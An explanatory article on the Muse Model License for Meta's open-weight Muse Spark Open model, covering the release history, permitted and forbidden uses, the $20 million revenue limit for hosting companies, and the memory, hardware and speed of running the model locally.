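# The license of Meta's Muse Spark Open: what it permits, what it restricts and who can use the model

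## What Meta released and what a model license does

Meta released Muse Spark Open, an AI model for writing software and carrying out long computer tasks, on 15 October 2026. It published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so that other people can run it on their own machines. Anyone who downloads the weights does so under Meta's own Muse Model License. How well the model fits the "Open" in its name depends mostly on that license. Developers pay no fee to adapt the model or ship it inside their own software, as Riley reported in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026). But a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million in a 12-month period.

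### The model

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and a context window of 1 million tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and for most purposes "parameters" and "weights" mean the same thing. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. The context window is the most that the model can take into account at once. A million tokens is very roughly 700,000 English words, enough for the whole code of a fairly large program. Prompts can mix text with images, audio or video.

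Meta devoted much of the model's training to agentic work, in which a model plans a step, carries it out with a tool, looks at the result and decides what to do next. According to *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by the Meta team that works on the PyTorch machine-learning software, Meta trained the model on debugging sessions and on code changes that span many files. It also trained the model to browse the web, operate a computer and delegate parts of a job to copies of itself.

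Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable US open-weight model to date. In Meta's benchmark table, as Riley summarized it, the model scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of agent work, against 31.1 for Inkling and 27.2 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the American companies Thinking Machines Lab and Nvidia. Three Chinese open models beat it on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it scored 76.4 and the leader, Kimi K3, scored 85. It had the best score in the table, 89.2, on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model given a task in plain language can work out which of 220 tools to call and in what order. A developer who dislikes Meta's terms and mainly wants help with code therefore has other models to choose from, though fewer if the model has to be American.

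### Why there are two parameter counts

In an ordinary neural network, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Muse Spark Open has a different design, a mixture of experts. Some layers of such a network contain many separate sub-networks, the experts, along with a small extra network, the router. When a token arrives, the router scores the experts and picks the few with the highest scores. Only those few process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the experts that scored higher. Written out, the layer computes

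y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

where x is the token's current representation, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives to that expert, and the sum runs over the chosen experts alone.

Muse Spark Open uses about 5% of its parameters, 42 billion out of 816 billion, for any one token. The arithmetic per token is therefore about what an ordinary 42-billion-parameter model would need. Because the next token may go to different experts, *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers* (Owen, 2026) concludes that all 816 billion parameters must be in memory, even though most of them are idle at any moment. The free download is therefore of little direct use to a person with one ordinary computer, whatever the license allows.

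### Access through an API, open weights and open source

Most people who use a leading AI model don't have a copy of it. They reach it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The model runs on the provider's machines, which receive the customer's text and send back an answer. The provider sets the price, can see the traffic, and can change the model or cut a customer off. For example, Meta offers much lower prices on its own API, according to the documentation, to customers on a "contributor" tier who let it train future models on their prompts and the model's answers.

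Users can download the files of an open-weight model. Once a copy is on someone else's server, Meta cannot raise its price, read what passes through it or switch it off. Meta's remaining control over that copy is the legal control the license gives it, so the wording of the license matters much more than the terms of an API, which Meta can shut down.

The two forms of access overlap because other companies also offer Muse Spark Open through their own APIs. Meta named seven that did so from the first day: Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI. Their customers are in nearly the same position as Meta's API customers, but they can switch to another host or to their own hardware and keep the same model. The revenue limit applies to companies that sell this kind of service.

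"Open source" is a narrower term than "open weight". The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves "open source" for AI whose license lets anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. A model is open-weight if its weights can be downloaded, whatever conditions its license sets.

People confuse open weights with open source, including people at Meta. The PyTorch post has "Open Weights" in its title but recommends the model as "a top open source choice for safety". In August, when Meta had only promised the release, Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* said the model would "go open source". gen-ai.news' *Welcome Muse Spark Open* (2026) went further and said people could download, run and fine-tune the model without "special agreements". That is true for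 a hobbyist or a researcher, but a hosting company above the revenue limit could breach the license by relying on it.

### From closed to open in six months

Meta had long released model weights, including those of its Llama models, but it withheld the weights of Muse Spark when it launched the model on 8 April 2026. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described it as Meta's first AI model without open weights. Muse Spark was also the first product of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the research group under Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. People could use the model in the Meta AI app and on Meta's website, and a few select partners got a private preview of the API. Fortune (2026) pointed out at the time that this made Muse Spark more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which any developer could buy access to.

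Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, wrote on Threads on the day Muse Spark launched that the Muse family would include new open source models. New versions soon followed. According to *Muse Spark*, a page on the model by the software vendor Mixpeek, version 1.1 opened the API to developers on 9 July, and version 1.2 came out on 5 August together with Muse Code, a coding agent that runs in a terminal.

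Meta made its change of course public on 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion parameters. Meta had distilled it from Muse Spark, meaning that it trained the small model on the large one's outputs. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing models, announced that Muse Glimmer was available under Apache 2.0, a standard license with few conditions. The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that America needed open models to answer the Chinese ones. Meta also said it planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, Fortune (2026) reported.

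There was also a commercial case for releasing the model. Constellation Research noted that the cost of running AI models had surged and that business customers wanted more control over the models they used. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it can give a model away without undercutting its main income, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling theirs. This is an outside analyst's reading of Meta's motives, but it fits the license quite well. The uses Meta allows for free cost it little, and the one it wants to negotiate over is resale of the model by sizable companies.

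Meta kept the promise on 15 October. By then, version 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model, and a newer Muse Spark, version 1.3, had been out since 2 September. The two versions may differ only modestly, since PyTorch states that Muse Spark Open and 1.3 share a base model, which would mean the differences come from later stages of training. Meta also gave the open version additional safety training because it would run without the filters around Meta's own services.

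The larger gap is between Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder. According to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026), Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October, three days before the open release. It kept both closed. Meta says Muse Spark Open is less capable than Wonder, but the difference is hard to judge from outside because Meta published no benchmark results for Wonder.

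According to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), Wang explained the split to Bloomberg by saying that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. This seems to conflict with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a podcast about five weeks earlier that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, as Meta was now doing with Wonder. Both positions can be defended, for instance by arguing that each model should become open after some delay. But Meta has made no general commitment to do this, and developers who build on Muse Spark Open have no assurance that a successor will be released on the same terms.

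Wang also told Bloomberg that open source AI would come to dominate the sector, that it had to stay centered in the United States, and that developers in China would probably use Muse Spark Open too. If Meta wants wide adoption, every restriction in the license works against that aim, because developers can easily download the Chinese models that outperform Meta's on coding.

### What a license does

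Copyright law reserves certain acts to the owner of a protected work, chiefly copying it, distributing it and making adapted versions, even when the owner has put the work on a public website. Downloading a model makes a copy, and uploading a modified version for others to use involves all three acts. A license is the owner's permission to do these things, usually with conditions. A downloader who has no license, or who breaks its conditions, may have no right to copy or use the files.

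Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights, because copyright protects works that people create and the weights are numbers produced by an automatic process. This is one reason companies also rely on contracts. In a contract, the user promises something in exchange for access, and that promise can be binding whether or not copyright protects the files. A contract can also restrict uses that copyright law hardly addresses, such as military use.

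Relying on a contract also has a weakness, because a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Meta partly addresses this at the point of download. Mixpeek describes the weights as gated on Hugging Face, which means users must log in and accept the publisher's conditions before they can get the files. If someone receives the files from a colleague without going through this step, Meta's claim against that person would rest more heavily on copyright.

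The opening of Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) relies on both contract and copyright. That license covers an older model and does not show what the Muse terms contain, but its form is typical. The word "Agreement" in its title is the language of contract, and it sets terms for "use, reproduction, distribution and modification". Copyright reserves the last three to the owner. "Use" is broader, and restrictions on it depend largely on the user having agreed to them.

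Third-party copies of the model can also come under Meta's license. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and training models, has put a compressed version of the weights on Hugging Face for people with less memory. The page for this version, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, lists its license as "muse-model-license", so people can see the license's name without visiting Meta's own page.

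A company's lawyers usually already know a standard license such as Apache 2.0 and can approve a model released under it in minutes. A license that one company has written for itself takes longer to review, because the lawyers have to read it clause by clause and have no settled practice to consult where the wording is unclear.

Meta's announcement describes the license in a single sentence, which says that Meta is releasing the weights "with limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free." The phrase "limited commercial terms" can mean that the license limits commercial use, or that it contains only a few terms about commerce. "Many developers" implies that others will have to pay, but Meta does not specify which. AiSeek's summary changed "many" to "most", a stronger claim than Meta made. The announcement does not mention the revenue limit, the label that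 products built on the model have to show, or the forbidden uses, all of which Riley reported the same day. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) does mention in its headline that there are conditions.

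## What the Muse Model License permits, requires and forbids

Riley's four-sentence summary of the Muse Model License covers the free uses, the revenue limit, a label that products built on the model must show, and a ban on military and critical infrastructure uses. A summary this short leaves out definitions and exceptions, which often decide real cases. The license itself is worth reading for anyone about to spend serious money on the model, and Riley's article links to the model's Hugging Face page for it.

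### Accepting the license

Meta distributes the weights through Hugging Face, Amazon SageMaker AI, Google Cloud Model Garden and Microsoft Foundry Models. On Hugging Face, the person who logs in and accepts the conditions may also be committing their employer, so a company should decide who is allowed to accept them. On the three cloud platforms, the customer has to follow both Meta's terms and those of its contract with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

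Customers who use the model through a host such as Together AI have a contract with the host, not with Meta. Meta's list of forbidden uses would bind them only if the host included it in its own terms. Licenses can require hosts to do this, but Riley does not mention such a requirement here. A water company that rents access through an API should check both the host's terms and Meta's license.

### Running, adapting and sharing the model

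A furniture chain with $2 billion in revenue that runs the model on its own servers to help its own programmers would probably owe Meta nothing. The only paid arrangement Riley describes is for companies that sell the model as a hosted service, which the chain doesn't do. This is an inference, because Riley says that adapting the model and shipping it in software are free but doesn't say the same of internal use, and Meta promises free use only to "many developers".

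The permission to adapt the model is much clearer. Meta invites developers to tune it with TorchTitan, a training tool from the PyTorch project. PyTorch says the tool supports supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for good results. A games studio could train the model on the studio's own code without paying a license fee.

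Permission to ship the model inside other software implies permission to distribute copies of it, at least as part of a product. For example, a company that makes an offline coding tool could presumably install the weights on a customer's servers.

A university that wants to publish a fine-tuned version usually has no product to put it in and would just upload the new weights. Unsloth's compressed copy on Hugging Face is weak evidence that Meta accepts this kind of sharing too. Meta's announcement lists Unsloth's software among the supported ways to run the model, so Unsloth may have had Meta's permission in advance.

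The university could not safely release its version under Apache 2.0 unless Meta's license allowed it, because the new model would still consist largely of Meta's work and the university can't grant rights it doesn't hold. Many teams avoid uploading a full model by publishing an adapter, a small file of changes that is useless without the original weights. Whether the Muse terms cover an adapter depends on how the license defines a derivative model.

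### What the model produces

In the United States, copyright requires a human author, so code that a model writes with little human input may belong to nobody. A license can still restrict what users do with that code. Riley reports no such restriction, but could easily have left one out of a four-sentence summary.

The restriction most likely to matter is one on using the model's outputs to train other models. For example, a start-up might have Muse Spark Open solve 100,000 programming problems and then train a small model on the solutions. Some model licenses don't restrict this, some attach conditions to the new model, and others forbid it. The start-up should find out which applies before it generates the data, since it can't easily remove the solutions' influence from a finished model.

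### The label

Riley reports that products built on the model must display the words "Built with Muse Spark Open". A company that sells a legal research tool built on the model must therefore tell its customers which model it uses, which some companies would rather not disclose. The furniture chain doesn't sell a product built on the model, so the requirement probably doesn't apply to it.

The wording of this rule matters more than usual for a coding model. Meta tested Muse Spark Open by having it fix bugs and add features in Ice Cubes, an open-source app for the social network Mastodon. In everyday English, someone could say that those parts of Ice Cubes were built with the model, but the app does not contain the model and runs without it. Riley's phrase "built on it" suggests that the rule covers products that depend on the model. This reading is also more practical, because otherwise a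 programmer who accepted one suggested bug fix might have to put Meta's label on the whole program.

A developer also needs to know where the label has to go, because a line in the documentation is little burden, while a notice on an app's main screen advertises Meta. Products that combine several models raise a similar problem if each model's maker wants a label.

### Military and critical infrastructure uses

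Criminal law already covers many of the worst uses of a coding model, such as breaking into a bank's computers. The two bans that Riley reports also cover lawful work, such as writing the mostly mundane software that armies and power companies regularly buy.

Compliance with these bans depends almost entirely on the user, because technical safeguards can do little to enforce them. The open version's extra safety training can help it refuse an obviously dangerous request, but a request to fix a scheduling program often contains no sign of whether the program belongs to a bakery or a naval base.

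Meta's restriction on "critical infrastructure" is more likely to be a ban on using the model to operate critical systems than a ban on every organization in a critical sector. The US government's list of critical sectors has long included financial services, health care, food and agriculture, and information technology. Barring every organization in them would shut out much of the economy, including most of the software companies that the model is meant for. It would also be an odd rule for a model that Meta distributes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the ban covers only the operation of critical systems, a water company could use the model to draft letters to customers but not to control its pumps. A programmer who uses it to debug the pump software would be somewhere in between and should get legal advice first.

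The military ban is similarly unclear in places. It presumably covers a weapons maker that puts the model in a drone. It is less clear whether it covers a university lab with a defense ministry grant, or a contractor that uses the model only in its civilian aircraft business. A defense contractor could also ask Meta for a separate license, since the owner of a work can offer it to different users on different terms.

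### Use outside the United States

Neither Meta's announcement nor Riley's report mentions a list of excluded countries. Meta executive Alexandr Wang expects developers in China to use the model, which suggests that the license doesn't bar them, but his remark gives them no legal right to use it. US sanctions and export controls apply regardless of the license's terms.

European users have a particular reason to check the license, because Meta's Llama 3.2 license did not grant rights in its multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) to people living in the European Union or companies based there. Muse Spark Open is also multimodal. Nebius, one of the launch hosts, is Dutch, so Meta accepts at least one European business offering the model. But Kitson notes that Nebius receives substantial investment from Meta, so it may well have its own terms.

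### Other clauses to check

Several other clauses could matter a great deal to particular users, and neither Meta's announcement nor Riley's summary covers them. Before relying on the model, a user should look for answers to these questions in the license:

- Does the list of forbidden uses go beyond the two that Riley reports? A company that screens job applicants or gives medical advice may find its field on the list, even where the work is legal.
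- May users train the model to stop refusing requests? A security firm might want this so that the model will help it test its own network.
- Who pays when the model causes damage? Free models usually come without a warranty. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the company that deployed it should expect to bear the loss, and some licenses also make the user cover claims against the model's maker.
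- Does the license cover Meta's patents? Copyright permission alone does not protect a user from a patent claim. Some licenses also end a user's rights if the user sues the licensor, which would matter to a company already in a patent dispute with Meta.
- What ends the license? A start-up that forgets the label would much prefer a warning and 30 days to fix the mistake to an immediate loss of its rights. It should also check whether it would have to delete its fine-tuned versions.
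- Can Meta change the terms for copies that people have already downloaded? If the forbidden uses are on a separate web page that Meta can edit, a product that complies today might not comply next year. Users should save a dated copy of the license, and of any policy it refers to, on the day they download the weights.

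## The $20 million revenue limit on hosted services

A company that sells Muse Spark Open as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once it "has passed $20 million in gross revenue over a 12-month period", as Riley puts it. The rule doesn't apply to companies that only run the model for themselves, whatever their revenue, or to companies that sell access to it but are below the revenue limit.

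Riley's wording is enough to decide clear cases, but a company near the $20 million limit needs the license's own definitions of revenue and hosted service.

### Which revenue counts

Gross revenue is a company's income from sales before subtracting any costs. Hosts spend much of their income on machines, so they can reach $20 million in revenue with little profit. A host with $21 million in sales and $25 million in costs is losing money but still needs an agreement.

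The limit seems to apply to a company's whole revenue, not only to what it earns from the model. On this reading, a web-hosting company that earns $25 million a year, $200,000 of it from Muse Spark Open, would need Meta's agreement. A host that earns $19 million a year, all of it from Muse Spark Open, would not, although it makes 95 times as much from the model. If Meta counted only revenue from the model, far fewer companies would reach the limit. At the price most hosts charged at launch, a host would have to process about 3.6 trillion input tokens and generate as many output tokens to earn $20 million.

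The limit is harder to apply to corporate groups. A telephone company with $10 billion in revenue could set up a subsidiary to sell access to the model, and the subsidiary would start with no revenue. Licensors usually prevent this by adding up the revenue of all companies under the same control. Meta probably did so too, though Riley doesn't mention it. Under such a clause, a start-up with $2 million in revenue might need an agreement on the day its sale to a large group closed.

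Whether a marketplace exceeds the limit may depend on accounting rules. OpenRouter, one of the launch hosts, passes its customers' requests on to other companies' machines and charges a fee. If customers pay a marketplace like this $30 million and it pays $28 million to the companies that run the models, it could report revenue of $30 million if the rules treat it as the seller, or $2 million if they treat it as an agent.

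The 12 months could be a financial year or any 12 months in a row. Riley's phrase, "a 12-month period", suggests any 12 months, which is the stricter test. Take a host with these half-yearly revenues:

- January to June 2027: $6 million
- July to December 2027: $12 million
- January to June 2028: $13 million
- July to December 2028: $5 million

This host earns $18 million in each calendar year, so it stays under the limit if Meta counts by calendar year. But it earns $25 million between July 2027 and June 2028. By the end of 2028, its revenue for the past 12 months is back to $18 million, but it might still need the agreement, because "has passed" could mean that exceeding the limit once is enough.

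### What counts as a hosted service

In a hosted service, customers use the model over the internet while it runs on the provider's machines. The clearest example is a company that sells API access and charges by the token. A company that gives customers software that includes the weights, to run on their own servers, is not providing a hosted service.

Most business software now runs online, which makes a hosted service hard to define. For example, an accounting program that customers open in a browser might use the model to explain why two figures don't match. The customers would be using the model over the internet on the software company's machines, so a broad definition would cover the program. But they would be paying for accounting software, and the company could fairly argue that it has built the model into its own product.

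The company probably has the better argument, since Riley refers to companies that sell "the model". One workable test is to ask what the product would still do without the model. The accounting program would still keep accounts, but a rebranded general chat assistant would have almost nothing left to sell, so its owner should assume that it needs an agreement once revenue exceeds $20 million.

The word "sells" may also matter. A university that lets researchers elsewhere use its copy for free isn't selling anything. It is less clear whether a free chat site that earns money from advertising is. Many licenses cover anyone who makes a model "available" to others, which avoids the question.

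A host probably can't avoid the limit by altering the model. Hosts routinely serve compressed versions to save memory. *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price table by MapleHill Labs, shows that Baseten and Nebius were serving Muse Spark Open in a 4-bit format the day after its release. If compressed copies fell outside the license, the limit would be of little use to Meta. Unsloth's compressed copy carries the same license, so a host that downloads it should expect the same limit.

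### The limit applied to particular companies

The answers below apply the rule as Riley reports it.

| Company | Does it need an agreement? | Settled or unclear? |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up with $5 million in revenue that sells API access | No | Settled, unless a larger group owns it |
| A bank with billions in revenue that uses the model internally | No | Settled |
| A software firm with $50 million in revenue whose customers install its product on their own machines | No | Settled |
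| The same firm, if its product runs online | Probably not | Unclear |
| A consultancy with $100 million in revenue that runs the model for one client | Only if it uses its own machines, and perhaps not even then | Unclear |
| A host that passes $20 million in the middle of the year | Yes | Settled, but not the date by which it must sign |
| A company that rents cloud machines to run its own copy | No | Settled |

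The limit could affect even the bank. Large banks often put their computing into a separate subsidiary, which charges the rest of the group for its services. That subsidiary formally sells a hosted service and may have hundreds of millions in revenue. Meta is very unlikely to want to charge for this, and many licenses treat a corporate group as a single user, but the bank's lawyers should check that this one does.

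Whether the consultancy is offering a hosted service depends mostly on where it installs the model. If the model runs on the client's servers or in the client's cloud account, the consultancy is selling labor and the client is running the model. If the client connects to the consultancy's servers, the arrangement looks like a hosted service with one customer, and Riley mentions no minimum number of customers. The consultancy can avoid the question by using the client's account.

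A company that rents cloud machines to run its own copy of the model isn't selling the model to anybody. The cloud provider earns money by renting out machines that could run anything. The distinction between renting out machines and selling the model gets less clear as the provider does more of the work, for example by offering a button that starts a machine with the model already loaded. The Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms that distribute the weights are also services for deploying models. Each of the three companies takes in $20 million in less than an hour, so if Meta regards any of this as hosting, they need agreements with Meta.

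### What happens when a host crosses the line

Riley reports no grace period for signing the agreement after a host passes $20 million. A careful host would therefore add up its last 12 months of revenue every month and assume that the agreement must be in place before the sale that takes it over the limit.

He also doesn't report a price. Unless the license commits Meta to standard terms, it could ask for a share of revenue or a fixed fee, or refuse to sign. A host that Meta turned down would have to stop selling the model or risk a claim for breach of the license.

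A host has the least bargaining power just after it passes $20 million in revenue. By then its customers have built products on the model, and withdrawing it would disrupt their work and perhaps breach the host's contracts with them. The host would do better to approach Meta at $10 million or $12 million, when it can still credibly threaten to move its customers to another model. *Muse Spark Open* (Fernandez, 2026) advises companies to have a lawyer check their intended use against Meta's commercial terms before development starts. For a host, that check should cover the business it hopes to have in two years as well as its current one.

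### The seven launch hosts

In its announcement, Meta mentioned no agreements with the seven companies that offered the model through their own APIs from the first day. Several of them almost certainly have revenue well above $20 million, so they presumably signed agreements with Meta before the launch, but the terms are not publicly documented.

Near the end of the announcement, Meta lists Together AI, Fireworks, Baseten, Modal and OpenRouter as "Hosted Inference Partners" and leaves out Groq and Nebius. The difference between the two lists could easily be an editing slip, so it doesn't establish that only the five listed companies have agreements. Nebius was already serving the model when MapleHill Labs compiled its table early the next morning. Groq wasn't in that table, so it may have started later.

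The prices are more suggestive, because all five hosts in the table charged the same as Meta's own API did for Muse Spark 1.3. Fernandez found the same prices at Together AI, Fireworks and OpenRouter about a week after the launch. Hosts of a downloadable model often undercut one another, so identical prices could mean that Meta set a price in its agreements or takes a cut that leaves little room for discounts. Or every host may have started by copying Meta's price, as sellers of a new product often do. These were also list prices, and large customers may have negotiated lower ones.

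### Why Meta wants an agreement with large hosts

Meta now competes with these hosts. In July 2026 it opened a paid API for Muse Spark 1.1, the first time it had charged outside developers for one of its AI models, according to American Companies' *Meta Launches Paid Muse Spark 1.1 API for Developers*. *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the paid tier as part of Meta's search for ways to earn money from its AI projects. The business has since grown, and Meta also sells image generation through the API.

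Muse Spark Open is a close substitute for what Meta sells. It has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, as PyTorch notes, so a developer who can get it from Together AI has less reason to pay Meta. Because the hosts did not pay to train the model, without some limit they could charge little more than the cost of running the machines and take Meta's customers.

Meta also loses data when programmers use another host, and records of their work are valuable for training a coding model. Users of its API's contributor tier let Meta train on their work, and the tier runs the same weights as the standard one, according to Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*. The tier itself gives Meta some protection, since it costs less than a tenth of what other hosts charge and they would struggle to match that price. But many businesses won't let anyone train on their code, whatever the discount, and Meta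 and the hosts compete for them at about the same price.

The limit also fits Meta's plan for growth. Alexandr Wang expects users to start small and then scale up. A young host can build a business on the model at no cost, and Meta can ask for a share once the business passes the limit. Customers who start with the free weights and later want a stronger model may also buy Muse Wonder, which Meta sells for roughly three to five times as much per token.

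Meta had similar arrangements for its Llama models. Adebayo (2025), in *Meta agreed to share revenue with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals*, reported on an unredacted filing in Kadrey v. Meta, in which the plaintiffs accuse Meta of training its models on pirated books. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Meta received a percentage of what hosts earned from people using Llama. Adebayo's article is muddled in places about who paid whom, but it treats the deals as a source of income for Meta. The filing mattered to the plaintiffs because it suggested that Meta made money quite directly from models it had allegedly trained on their books.

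The filing did not name the hosts in these deals. Adebayo lists Meta's main Llama partners, including Groq, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, but being a partner doesn't prove that a company shared revenue. Zuckerberg said that if a company like Microsoft, Amazon or Google resold Meta's models, "we think we should get some portion of the revenue".

In July 2024 Zuckerberg had also written that selling access to Llama was not Meta's business model. The two statements are compatible if "selling access" means running an API, which Meta didn't charge for at the time, but a reader of the 2024 post could easily have concluded that Meta earned nothing from Llama. The revenue limit on Muse Spark Open is at least more transparent, because a host can learn before it starts that it may have to pay later.

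Based on the Llama deals, a revenue share is the most likely form for the new agreements, though the deals don't show what Meta charges for Muse Spark Open. They also suggest that the limit is aimed mainly at the big cloud companies and at specialist hosts such as Together AI. None of the three companies Zuckerberg named is among the seven launch hosts, although all three distribute the weights. They may not have wanted to sell the model by the token on Meta's terms, or they may be slower to add new models.

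### Is the limit a fair price?

The argument for the limit is that Meta paid to train the model and needs a reason to release the next one. It gives the model away to nearly everyone and charges only companies whose product is the model itself. If those companies owed nothing, competition among them would push the price down toward the cost of the machines. Customers would benefit this year, but Meta would have little reason to release another model. Meta kept the first Muse Spark entirely closed, so without a limit it may not release weights at all.

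This is a good argument for charging hosts, but a weaker one for using total revenue to decide which hosts pay. Total revenue doesn't measure how much a company gains from Meta's work, as the example of the web-hosting company with $200,000 in model sales shows. Meta could instead have published a royalty on revenue from the model above some amount. Hosts could then have worked out their costs in advance, and those that earned the most from the model would still have paid Meta.

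The main objection to the limit is that every large host needs the consent of Meta, which sells a rival service. Customers benefit when many hosts compete on price, speed and reliability. Reliability varied widely in the first hours after the release, when MapleHill Labs recorded uptime ranging from 86% at Fireworks to 100% at Baseten and Modal. Meta could use its control over consent to keep prices up or to keep out a host that threatened its API. There is no evidence that it has done either, and the identical launch prices are too ambiguous to count as evidence.

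Competition from other models limits Meta's power over hosts to some extent. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that before the release of Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, China had more than 20 open-weight models better than the best Western ones. A host that dislikes Meta's terms can offer several of these Chinese models instead, but its customers may not accept them. Lambert considers Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by quite some margin. Meta therefore has the most power over hosts that serve American banks, government suppliers and other cautious buyers, at least until another American company releases a model as good.

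Large customers can also rent machines and run their own copy without Meta's consent, which limits how much a host can charge them. A small software company that needs the model for an hour a day can't sensibly do the same, so it depends much more on competition among hosts.

The burden is probably heaviest for hosts with revenue of $20 million to $100 million. Amazon or Google can negotiate with Meta as equals, and a start-up with $5 million in revenue doesn't have to negotiate. A host with $30 million has to pay lawyers to reach an agreement with a much larger competitor, and it can offer little that Meta couldn't get from its seven existing hosts. Some companies of that size will decide that the model isn't worth the trouble and offer a Chinese one instead, which is the opposite of what Zuckerberg says he wants from American open models.

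## Hardware, speed and cost of running the model

Most people can run Muse Spark Open without owing Meta anything, so their main cost is hardware. The desktop setup that Meta promotes, two Apple Mac Studios with up to 512 GB of memory each, costs about $44,600. A hosting service would charge about $9 a day for the amount of text the two machines could produce by answering one request at a time, day and night. For a single user, a hosting service is therefore cheaper. A private copy makes more sense for organizations that can keep the hardware busy or whose data has to stay on site.

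### How much memory the weights need

All the weights have to be in memory, and the amount is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

According to Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026), the model's native format uses 16 bits per weight. At that size, its 816 billion weights take up 1,632 GB (816 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte). An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 GB of memory.

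Quantization shrinks the weights by storing each one with fewer bits. At 8 bits, the weights take 816 GB. Apple tested the model in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. In this format, every group of 16 weights also shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which adds half a bit per weight. At 4.5 bits, the formula gives 459 GB.

The smaller format is somewhat less accurate because it can store only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. If a group's scaling factor is 0.02 and one of its weights is 0.054, dividing gives 2.7, which rounds to 3, and the computer later reads the weight as 0.06. Such errors partly cancel out over billions of weights, and good 4-bit versions usually perform close to the originals. The loss varies by task, though, so a buyer should test the 4-bit version on the tasks it will be used for.

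Apple reports that its 4-bit version takes about 493 GB, which is 34 GB more than the formula gives. The likely reason is that some parts of the model stay at higher precision. Fernandez reports that each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, or one in 32. If the experts hold E billion parameters and the rest of the model holds S billion, then

E + S = 816 and E/32 + S = 42

so E is about 799 and S about 17. Keeping those 17 billion shared parameters at 16 bits and the experts at 4.5 would take 483 GB, which is close to Apple's figure.

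Data centers run models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. A server usually has eight of them. The table shows which hardware can hold each version of the model.

| Version | Weights | Large enough | Too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,632 GB | Eight Nvidia B300 or AMD MI350X GPUs (over 2,000 GB) | Eight Nvidia B200 GPUs (about 1,500 GB) |
| 8-bit | 816 GB | Eight Nvidia H200 GPUs (1,128 GB) | Eight Nvidia H100 GPUs (640 GB) |
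| 4-bit | 493 GB | Eight H100 GPUs, or two 512 GB Macs | One 512 GB Mac |

Two Macs could also hold the 8-bit version, with about 200 GB to spare. They would generate text at roughly half the speed, because they would read about twice as much data for each token.

### Why one Mac is too small

At 493 GB, the 4-bit weights alone would nearly fill a 512 GB Mac. The operating system needs some of what is left, and so does the model's working memory. While a model writes, the software stores a set of numbers, known as keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. Without them it would have to process the whole text again for each new token. In a standard design, each token takes

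2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

For a hypothetical model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, the key-value cache takes about 0.33 MB per token. A prompt of 8,192 tokens would take 2.7 GB, which might just fit on one Mac, but a million tokens would take 328 GB. Muse Spark Open may need much less, because many newer models compress this cache. One Mac would still have little room for the long coding sessions Meta built the model for.

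Two Macs have about 530 GB left after loading the 4-bit weights. They can divide the work in two ways. In pipeline parallelism, the first Mac runs the first half of the layers and passes the result to the second, which runs the rest. Apple describes this as very simple to set up, but one Mac waits while the other works, so a single user gets no extra speed. In tensor parallelism, both Macs work on every layer at the same time, which can be faster, but they have to exchange results many times per token.

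Those exchanges used to be too slow. Geerling reported in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* that RDMA, which lets one computer read another's memory directly, cut the delay between linked Macs from 300 microseconds to under 50. If the hypothetical 80-layer model needed two exchanges per layer, the old delay would add 48 milliseconds to every token, enough by itself to limit the pair to 21 tokens per second. At 50 microseconds, the exchanges would add 8 milliseconds.

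### How fast the model runs on Macs

Apple published its tests on 15 October, the day Meta released the model. With 4-bit weights and a context of 8,192 tokens, two Mac Studios with M5 Ultra chips generated 24.99 tokens per second, and four generated 36.73. A software company that used four machines instead of two would pay twice as much for 47% more speed.

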